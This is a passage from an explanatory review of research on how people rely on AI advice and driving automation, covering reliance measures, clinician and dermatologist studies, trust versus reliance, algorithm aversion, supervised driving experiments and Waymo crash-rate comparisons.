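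The same person can be judged differently depending on the view used. The operator in the table who never switches ignores the tool completely. But she independently makes the same error as the tool in three of the ten cases where it is wrong, so under the traditional view she over-relies on 30 per cent of its wrong advice. The two-step design solves this problem only if researchers use the first answer in their calculation.

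Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. An operator who abandons a wrong answer for the tool's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, but appropriate reliance in the usual sense.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios seem the best of these measures for judging whether people can tell good advice from bad, but they are calculated from only 19 of the 100 cases in the example. Relative self-reliance is based on just seven of those, so changing one decision moves it by 14 percentage points. An experiment with 15 or 20 cases per person can therefore estimate the ratios for a group, but not reliably for an individual.

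All three views also require a known correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. Some clinical decisions, such as whether to operate on a frail patient, may not have one either. In these cases, researchers can measure whether advice changed the decision but not whether following it was appropriate.

Researchers have also tested the field's main measures mostly on people with little at stake, who would not have to explain a mistake to a patient or an employer. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI rather than a working system. Raees and Papangelis included only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so the wider literature may differ.

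### Clinicians who agreed without changing their minds

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a large set of measures to four experiments with clinicians. It reports a total of 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the four samples it describes add up to 314 people. In each experiment, clinicians diagnosed real past cases, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and then diagnosed each case again.

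| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the tool | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Decisions changed to the tool's answer | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |

(Percentages are shares of all decisions.)

For all four tools, most of the agreement between doctor and tool was there before the doctors saw any advice, so a hospital that looked only at agreement rates might overestimate how much its doctors relied on the tools. In the knee MRI study, the clearest case, the radiologists' final diagnoses matched the tool's 71 per cent of the time, but they had switched to its answer in only 3 per cent of cases.

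Only about half of the changes in the MRI study were towards the tool's answer. In the rest, the radiologist had initially agreed with the tool and then switched to a different answer. Some people evidently change their minds just because they look at a case twice, so a two-step experiment needs a comparison group that looks twice without advice to separate this effect from the tool's influence.

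Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which averaged 0.51 across the four studies but was only 0.28 for the MRI radiologists. Clinicians get credit for switching to correct advice and for resisting wrong advice. When the clinician and the tool are both right initially, the clinician gets credit only for becoming more confident. A radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis therefore gets no credit when the tool agrees with her, so the low MRI score is not good evidence of poor judgement. However, when their first answer was wrong, these radiologists rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it, which is a better reason for concern.

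Küper and colleagues found a similar pattern among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, most recruited through the professional association of German dermatologists. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and showed them wrong AI ratings for five of the images.

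The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64 to 65 per cent. They switched to the correct answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10 per cent) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86 per cent) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would have given them 79 per cent accuracy, and choosing correctly every time either they or the AI had the right answer would have given about 90 per cent.

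The 86 per cent may reflect the dermatologists' reluctance to change their minds more than skill in spotting the AI's errors. When the AI contradicted them, they gave up correct answers in 14 per cent of cases and wrong answers in 10 per cent, so they seem to have paid little attention to whether the advice was good.

The weight of advice gives a slightly different result, with the dermatologists moving further towards correct advice than wrong advice. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, as both averages round to 0.1. The measures can conflict because the weight of advice includes cases where the dermatologist and the AI already leaned the same way.

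The scoring rule also affects both ratios. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A doctor who chose 50 because she was unsure therefore counted as wrong, and one who moved from 63 to 58 for a malignant lesion counted as having abandoned a correct diagnosis. The figures support the conclusion that the dermatologists rarely changed their minds, but they are too crude to show that these doctors were worse than chance at judging advice.

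### When does reported trust predict reliance?

In the student-support experiment, Spillner and colleagues compared each participant's trust score with two measures of reliance, the agreement rate and the switch rate. Both correlations were 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in reported trust account for about 6 per cent of the differences in reliance on either measure. The agreement and switch rates correlated with each other at 0.70, partly because every switch to the tool's answer also raises the agreement rate.

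Reported trust and reliance were about as weakly related among the dermatologists as among Spillner and colleagues' participants. Trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the weight the dermatologists gave to advice. Küper and colleagues print much higher figures for the two ratios, 24 per cent for relative AI reliance and 21 per cent for relative self-reliance, but their test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. The printed figures match the correlations, which must be squared to give the share of variation explained.

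Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure them separately. Lee and See's definitions already imply this, but the correlation of 0.25 probably understates the relationship. With only 15 decisions per person, the agreement rate of someone with a steady 73 per cent chance of agreeing on each case would vary by about 11 percentage points by chance, and the actual spread between participants was 12.5 points. Much of the difference between participants may therefore have been noise, which no questionnaire could predict.

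Another problem is that people in both experiments rated their trust after finishing the task. Some may have followed the advice because they trusted the tool, but others may have reported trust because its answers kept matching their own. A trust rating collected before the decision is better evidence that trust affects reliance, and some evidence suggests that such ratings predict whether people switch on later cases.

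Where trust predicts reliance, it predicts how much people rely on a tool, not how well they distinguish its correct advice from its wrong advice. Dermatologists who reported more trust were more likely to accept correct advice when their initial answer was wrong, but also more likely to accept wrong advice when their initial answer was right. Persuading them to trust the tool more would probably raise their overall accuracy in this experiment, because the tool was much more accurate than they were. If a tool were no more accurate than its users, more trust of this kind would not produce that gain.

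Reported trust can also fail to predict reliance within a single experiment. Spillner and colleagues' participants who knew little about university study reported less trust in the AI than the others did but followed its advice just as often, perhaps because they doubted themselves as well as the tool. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

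Trust is a particularly poor guide to reliance when people have practical reasons to use a tool or avoid the alternative. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but said they often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They expected AI to make mistakes but relied on it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge their questions. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

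Pal and colleagues interviewed eight student volunteers about their habits, so the study can't establish how common this is, and they did not observe the students' everyday use of AI. "Reliance" here also means turning to a tool for help, whereas in the other experiments it means accepting a particular answer. One student said they could check the AI's answers in private. Someone who often consults a tool, distrusts it and checks its output may be using it sensibly, but neither a trust score nor a count of how often they open the tool would show that.

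## Does better performance make people rely on a tool more?

In laboratory experiments, people usually rely more on automation when it makes fewer mistakes. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed six studies that varied an automated system's reliability, and found that trust and use consistently rose and fell with it. Too few of the studies published comparable figures to estimate how strongly. Better performance may not always increase reliance, because people compare a tool with an alternative, often their own skill, and may have seen only a few of its results.

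### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, let operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or through three automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and asked the operators to rate both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray published the central results in 1994.

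The operators tended to use automatic control when they rated their trust in it above their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. An operator who rates her trust in a controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 8 would therefore tend to run the plant by hand, and a better controller may not change that until her trust in it passes 8.

Lee's statistical model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence do not explain all of this, because the model also included each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control and, being autoregressive, used past values to predict later ones.

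Comparing the tool with oneself is rational if both ratings are roughly accurate. The operators' trust ratings adjusted slowly, with a fault affecting them for several later trials. Some operators also reacted much faster to the automation's failures than to their own. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to the automation, and the others kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

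Lee's results may seem inconsistent with the weak correlations between trust and reliance in other experiments. Patton averaged 25 such correlations and got 0.15, so differences in trust explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in use. Three of the 25 came from an early experiment by Lee and Moray and were slightly negative, but with 18 participants, the true correlations could easily have been zero.

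The two kinds of result are compatible because Patton's correlations compare different people, whereas Lee followed the same people over time. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the automation at 8 and her self-confidence at 9, and another rates his trust at 5 and his self-confidence at 3. She uses manual control and he uses the automation, although she trusts it more than he does. Both would still rely on it more if their own trust rose far enough.

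Patton's own experiments also support the idea that people compare their trust in a tool with their confidence in themselves. In a simulated warehouse, people with more trust and less self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not increase use, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, where people had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a third, how heavy people felt their workload was also affected use. An overloaded operator may sensibly hand a task to a tool she considers worse than herself, because it frees her for other work.

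### What people do after seeing errors

In three studies by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003), university students looked at slides of terrain and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

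Explaining why the aid might err prevented this. Students who received an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify doing so. Lee and See distinguish information about a tool's performance from information about its process, or how it works. Process information can justify more reliance if it helps the operator recognise the cases that the tool gets wrong. If it only makes the errors seem understandable, the operator has no reason to follow the tool more often, because the tool is no more accurate than before.

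Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, compared how people react to a tool's errors with how they react to a person's. They asked participants to forecast either how well business students had done on their course or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four groups. One group saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, a second saw how accurate a person's were, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Participants then chose whether the model's future forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. In four of the five studies that person was the participant, and in the fifth it was an earlier participant.

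| Study | Participants | Model's average error | People's average error | Confidence in model, having seen no forecasts | Confidence in model, having seen both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | 361 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 3.04 | 2.63 |
| Business students, all saw both | 206 | 22.6 | 29.1 | – | 2.77 |
| Airline passengers | 410 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 3.75 | 3.36 |
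| Business students, model or another person | 354 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 3.30 | 2.87 |

(Errors are in percentiles for students and ranks for states, in the practice forecasts of people who saw both. Confidence runs from 1 to 5.)

In all four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Even those who had seen it outperform a person were less likely to choose it, although this difference was not statistically significant in the first airline study. Seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the person.

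Some of this reaction is reasonable. The model's forecasts for students were off by 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts should have lost confidence. In the first study, 90 people saw both the model's forecasts and their own, but only 61 of them saw the model do better over their 15 practice cases. The other 29 had some evidence in their own favour, though the researchers had told them that analysts built the model using data on hundreds of past students.

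That excuse is much weaker for the airline forecasts, where the model made about half as much error as the human forecasters and roughly nine in ten people saw it do better. People also could not reasonably expect to overtake the model with practice. In the second study, their average error barely fell between the practice and paid forecasts, from 29.1 to 28.6 percentiles, and the model's remained below 23. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, and that most people who rated the two equally chose the human.

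The size of the model's lead may still have mattered. The published test results, converted to correlations, suggest that seeing both sets of forecasts had an effect on choice of about −0.38 in the first study of students, but only −0.12 and −0.15 in the airline studies, where the lead was much larger. The airline studies also used a different task, recruited people online and paid them for one forecast instead of ten, so the larger lead may not explain the weaker effect.

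Self-confidence affected reliance here, as it had in the pasteurisation plant. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, rather than within 5, people became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer chose the model. Moving away from the model was a mistake, because an easier target does not by itself make a person better than the model.

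Choosing badly cost these participants very little. In the first study, they would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Clinicians and drivers have more at stake, but they also have training that may justify more self-confidence.

### Why other experiments found a preference for algorithms

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. They read one of two true descriptions of the estimate, either that it was the average from earlier participants or that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates.

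People moved 45 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 30 per cent of the way towards the human's. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference when 215 people forecast the popularity of songs and 286 predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. They also described the attraction experiment to 199 researchers, who expected people to prefer the human advice.

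These results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, which other researchers often cite as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Seeing errors explains much of the difference between them. In the weight experiment, nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human.

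Reliance also depends partly on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues usually compared an algorithm with another adviser, and people tend to give too little weight to any adviser. When 403 people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, their preference for the algorithm was weaker if the human estimate was their own. People may therefore overrate their own judgement without being biased against algorithms in particular.

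How researchers measure reliance also affects how much of it they find. Someone who moves 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate is using it a good deal, but she still gives her own first guess slightly more weight. If she had to choose between her own estimates and the algorithm's for ten rounds, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, she might choose her own and appear to reject the algorithm entirely.

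Logg and colleagues' final experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. Confidence based on experience is reasonable if the experience has made someone better at the task than the tool, but the professionals' experience had not.

People also consider things other than accuracy. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers often preferred to have an algorithm decide, and that their preferences depended more on the relative costs and benefits of the algorithm and the human than on which was more accurate. That can be rational, since a slightly worse decision may be acceptable if it is much cheaper. In the same study, people tended to stay with whichever option was the default, which is harder to defend unless the default is a sign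 of quality.

Better performance can outweigh a preference for humans over AI. In experiments on medical care, participants preferred a human provider to an AI with the same record, but a reanalysis of the data found that they preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record.

People's willingness to rely on a tool also depends on the human adviser available. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 students in Colombia 30 hypothetical situations and asked whom they would consult. They chose an adult in 35 per cent of cases and an AI system such as ChatGPT in 28 per cent. AI was the most popular choice for factual questions, and students who trusted people less were more likely to choose it. Distrust of people is a sound reason to prefer AI only if people give worse advice, and the experiment did not measure the accuracy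 of either.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Operators may learn a tool's accuracy from the developer's figure, their own experience or both. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy participants observed both affected participants' trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they had observed.

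It is rational to use both kinds of information. Let a be the stated accuracy, and let m be the number of personally observed cases that the operator considers the claim to be worth. If she then sees the tool get k cases right out of n, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

(m × a + k) / (m + n).

Suppose a developer claims that its tool is 90 per cent accurate, and an operator sees it answer 7 out of 10 cases correctly. If she gives the claim the same weight as 20 observed cases, her estimate of the tool's accuracy falls to about 83 per cent. If she gives it the weight of 1,000 cases, her estimate stays at about 90 per cent. The larger weight makes sense if the developer tested the tool on many cases like hers, and the smaller one if the tests involved different patients or conditions. Under either assumption, she would be wrong to ignore the claim altogether after ten cases.

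People's impressions of a tool's accuracy can also change while its performance stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to review a simulated system that found objects in images. Some corrected the boxes it drew around objects, while others only marked whether its answers were right. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than the others did. Both groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy was constant.

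In two further experiments, participants adjusted the words a system had used to identify a text's topic. Correcting the system did not reduce their trust, and they thought its accuracy was improving when it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results to the tasks, because a box has a correct position but the choice of the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since images and text also differ in other ways. In both tasks, people's impressions of the system changed without any evidence from its performance.

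Language models may make accuracy harder to observe, since a wrong answer can be as well written as a correct one. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite earlier research in which models gave plausible wrong answers with apparent confidence and fluent answers made people less vigilant, but their own experiment tested neither effect. Confident wording is useful evidence only if the model is right more often when it sounds confident. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, the confidence figures were helpful but also led people to follow more of the tool's confident errors. A user who never notices an error has no reason to lose trust, so she may rely on a fluent tool more than on an equally accurate one whose mistakes are obvious.

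### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

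This is a demanding comparison, since a person with a tool can improve on her own work and still do worse than the tool. Suppose she is right in a share h of cases and the tool in a share t, and that when they disagree she follows the tool with probability q, whether or not it is right. Her accuracy is then

(1 − q) × h + q × t.

If an operator is right 70 per cent of the time, her tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and she follows it in half of their disagreements, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. If the tool were right 96 per cent of the time and she followed it just as often, she would be right 83 per cent of the time, so her accuracy would rise by only half as much as the tool's.

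Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI showed losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in content-creation tasks. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI working alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The formula cannot explain the gains, because a person who follows a weaker tool at random also ends up with accuracy between their own and the tool's. People who are better than the tool at a task are probably also better at recognising its mistakes. Where the tool is better, they are less able to tell when to overrule it. Patton similarly notes that people often make a team less accurate than the automation alone because they misjudge its correct recommendations. A more accurate tool can therefore improve people's decisions while also increasing how much accuracy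 they lose by not following it.

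## How does people's reliance on driving automation compare with how well it drives?

Drivers who supervise driving automation often rely on it more than they should, largely because it drives well most of the time. Passengers in driverless cars have better reason to rely on them, at least where Waymo operates. But that reason comes from crash statistics, and passengers could not discover it from their own rides.

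### Who must watch the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who must watch the road. The answers below for Levels 2 to 5 follow *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers.

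| Level | Who must watch the road? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver, who does all or most of the driving | Ordinary cars, with or without cruise control |
| 2 | The driver, at all times, while the car steers and controls its speed | Ford BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | The car, in specified conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over on request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
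| 4 | The car, in specified conditions, with no human supervision | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | None yet |

Level 2, or partial automation, is widely available in ordinary cars, while Level 3 cars are very rare. The answer for Level 3 is more complicated than the table suggests. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) note in *How Can I Trust You?* that a Level 3 driver may do other things during the journey but must still notice some kinds of vehicle failure.

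The levels of driving automation describe how the car and the person divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 car could in principle make more mistakes than a Level 2 car on the same road. Safety drivers in Level 4 test cars, such as the one in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, have much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

A supervising driver and a passenger need different information. The driver has to recognise when the car is about to make a mistake, and a good overall safety record is of limited use for that. The passenger cannot correct mistakes and decides only whether to get in, so she needs to know how the car's overall record compares with that of a taxi or her own driving.

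### Why is a car that rarely fails hard to supervise?

Suppose a Level 2 car fails and needs its driver's help once every 5,000 kilometres on average, and the driver travels 1,000 kilometres a month. If failures occur at random, the driver has an 82 per cent chance of going a month without one and a 30 per cent chance of going six months. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, the chance of going six months without one rises to 89 per cent.

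Each trouble-free month gives a driver another reason to expect that the car will drive safely. Looking away has had no bad consequences, so she may do it more often. She also gets no practice at taking over. When the car does fail, she has to realise that it will not act and then decide what to do, and she may have only a second or two for both.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and responds when a prediction is wrong. An obstacle looks bigger as a car approaches it. Someone driving manually brakes or steers before it grows much, because she expects nothing else to stop it growing, while someone who expects the automation to brake waits and lets it grow for longer. Other drivers may be following the traffic only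 in a general way, without predicting how large anything should look, and they have to start making such predictions again before they can notice that one is wrong.

Weaker supervision does not necessarily make a better system more dangerous. If every failure that the driver misses causes a crash, then

crashes per kilometre = failures per kilometre × share of failures the driver misses.

Suppose the driver of the original car misses 5 per cent of its failures and crashes once every 100,000 kilometres. If failures become ten times rarer but she now misses 30 per cent of them, she crashes about once every 167,000 kilometres. She is safer despite being a much worse supervisor, and she would have to miss half of all failures to cancel out the improvement. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough to make drivers inattentive but still fails fairly often.

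### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that 21 of 76 drivers on a test track hit an obstacle their car failed to avoid. Pipkorn and colleagues later studied videos of the same 76 drivers to find out when each one reacted.

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a track near Gothenburg and followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The automation was in fact a safety driver in the back seat, so it was highly reliable. The researchers had told the participants to supervise the car continuously and to intervene when necessary, for example if there were objects in the lane. Sixty participants had attended a training session.

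The obstacle was a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead as the participants drove over a crest, and then disappeared behind the car in front. That car suddenly changed lane when the obstacle was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. The participants' own car did not brake or warn them.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet among those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. When asked afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

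After the event, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to deal with the obstacle:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Drivers who hit the obstacle | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Started to steer | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

(Times are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the obstacle. The times for hands exclude drivers who already had them on the wheel. Four more drivers reported middling trust, and none of them crashed.)

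Drivers with high and low trust noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started to steer about 0.8 seconds later than the low-trust drivers. At 70 kilometres an hour, the car travels 16 metres in that time.

All 21 crashes involved drivers who reported high trust. This probably exaggerates how well trust predicts crashing, because drivers rated their trust after they knew what had happened. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only that trust and crashing were associated, not that trust caused the crashes. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

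The drivers' behaviour before the obstacle appeared is better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it. During the half-hour drive, 70 per cent of those who later crashed paid little visual attention to the road ahead. They became attentive when they saw the obstacle, but by then they may have lost track of what the car could do.

The participants had been warned about objects in the lane, but many seem to have given more weight to the 30 minutes of almost perfect driving they had experienced. That was a mistake, because the car had met no obstacles in that time, so its driving could not show how it would deal with one. Participants may also have made this mistake because, with a researcher in the back seat and a bag of rubbish in the lane, they assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

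### Do drivers who trust a car watch it less?

*Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* tracked drivers' eyes and found that the high-trust group spent more time watching videos unrelated to driving. The low-trust group looked at the road more often, but they also reported a higher workload and had wider pupils, a sign of mental effort. Close supervision is tiring, and a driver who has to keep it up for a long journey may gain little from the automation.

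Studies disagree on whether drivers who trust the automation more monitor it less. Ebinger and colleagues cite several that found this relationship and others that did not. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), drivers who use such cars reported both trusting and monitoring them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.41 for trusting the car to keep its speed and distance, and 4.34 for monitoring how it performed.

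These answers may be sincere but inaccurate, because people are bad at noticing when they aren't paying attention. The same drivers said that partial automation led them to do more of what they already did while driving manually, such as texting, eating and looking at the scenery. A driver who believes she monitors the car most of the time may still be reading a message when the automation fails.

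Ebinger and colleagues measured trust and monitoring together in a driving simulator. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving made three 15-minute motorway drives in a Level 3 car and could watch YouTube on a tablet. They rated their trust eight times per drive on a scale from 1 to 7.

The first drive took place in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove. Participants trusted the car less during the second drive, watched the road more and took over more often, as sensible drivers should. But everyone did the sunny drive first, and the drifting was a sign of both worse driving by the car and greater risk, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences people were reacting to.

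In the third drive, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell at once and then gradually recovered to its earlier level. Drivers watched the road closely during each swerve but stopped when it ended, although they still trusted the car less than before. Anyone who had measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that they were still watching closely.

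Trust probably should not have recovered completely. Nobody had told the drivers why the car swerved or that the fault was fixed, and a few minutes of normal driving are weak evidence that a rare fault has gone away. Trust fell by the same amount whether the swerves came early or late in the drive.

Drivers respond better to failures they can anticipate. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail, and compared their responses to these failures with their responses to failures that gave no warning. Before predictable failures, the drivers changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. Such training helps only with limits that the manufacturer knows about and can describe, and the drivers on the Volvo track had also learned about their system's limits.

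A driver who does nothing is not always relying on the car too much. *Do you trust me?* describes drivers who had spent a couple of hours in an automated car on public roads. When the car made an evasive manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that suddenly appeared, most of them did not intervene. The paper interprets this as trust, although it did not use a trust questionnaire, and some drivers may have been too surprised to act. Because the car was already avoiding the hazard, leaving it alone may have been the right decision. On the Volvo track, the same inaction caused a crash because the car was not going to act. A driver may be unable to tell the two situations apart until it is too late to intervene.

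### What can a car detect about its driver?

Driver-monitoring systems usually detect the driver's hands through touch or small movements of the steering wheel, or monitor her eyes with a camera. If she seems inattentive, the car reminds her with a message, then typically with a sound.

Regulators have paid considerable attention to whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote their paper, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30 seconds, while most American states had no specific rule against driving hands-free. They also cite crash investigations, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) between 2017 and 2019, that found long periods of hands-off driving in cars with supervised automation. Some drivers had therefore stopped physically controlling the car, but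 the findings do not show that holding the wheel would have prevented the crashes.

The Volvo experiment tested this directly by requiring 30 of its 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off (26 per cent). The hands-on drivers did not start to steer any earlier either, so the rule did not make drivers who were waiting for the car to act take over sooner.

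Holding the wheel may matter more in other emergencies. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may correct it by reflex, and cannot easily use a phone with both hands. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car required drivers to hold the wheel only if they had ignored reminders to look at the road. More of those drivers then intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane.

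Cameras measure something closer to attention, but a camera would have detected almost nothing wrong with the Volvo drivers in the last two seconds. It could have detected more in the half-hour before. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead less, kept their gaze on a narrow area, or responded slowly to reminders. A monitoring system that recorded these habits might identify a risky driver well before an emergency, but one that checks only the driver's current gaze would not.

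All the Volvo drivers received the reminders after long or repeated glances away from the road, and 21 still hit the obstacle. More might have crashed without the reminders, but there was no group without them for comparison.

Some researchers would reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. People would then not have to monitor the automation, which they do badly. The eye tracker would have to be very accurate, because a false alarm would take control away from a driver who was paying attention.

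### How safely do driverless cars drive?

A driverless car needs no supervisor, so its crash rate directly measures the system's performance in traffic. A Standing General Order issued in 2021 by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not how far the vehicles drive, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats studies that include mileage as stronger evidence, but adds that they are only as good as the figures for human drivers they use for comparison.

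Companies also report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. To make the companies' reports comparable with those of ordinary drivers, IIHS researchers went through the reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

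Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. That is 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Because this estimate is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars drove few miles, their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

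*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than human drivers' for any of the 11 crash types studied. The biggest improvement was at junctions, where its rate of vehicle-to-vehicle collisions causing injury was 96 per cent lower. Waymo has since used the same methods to update the figures to June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

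| Outcome | Source | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report to police | IIHS | 50 million | 68% |
| Crash with any injury | IIHS | 50 million | 81% |
| Crash with any injury | Waymo | 271 million | 82% |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | Waymo | 271 million | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Waymo | 271 million | 95% |

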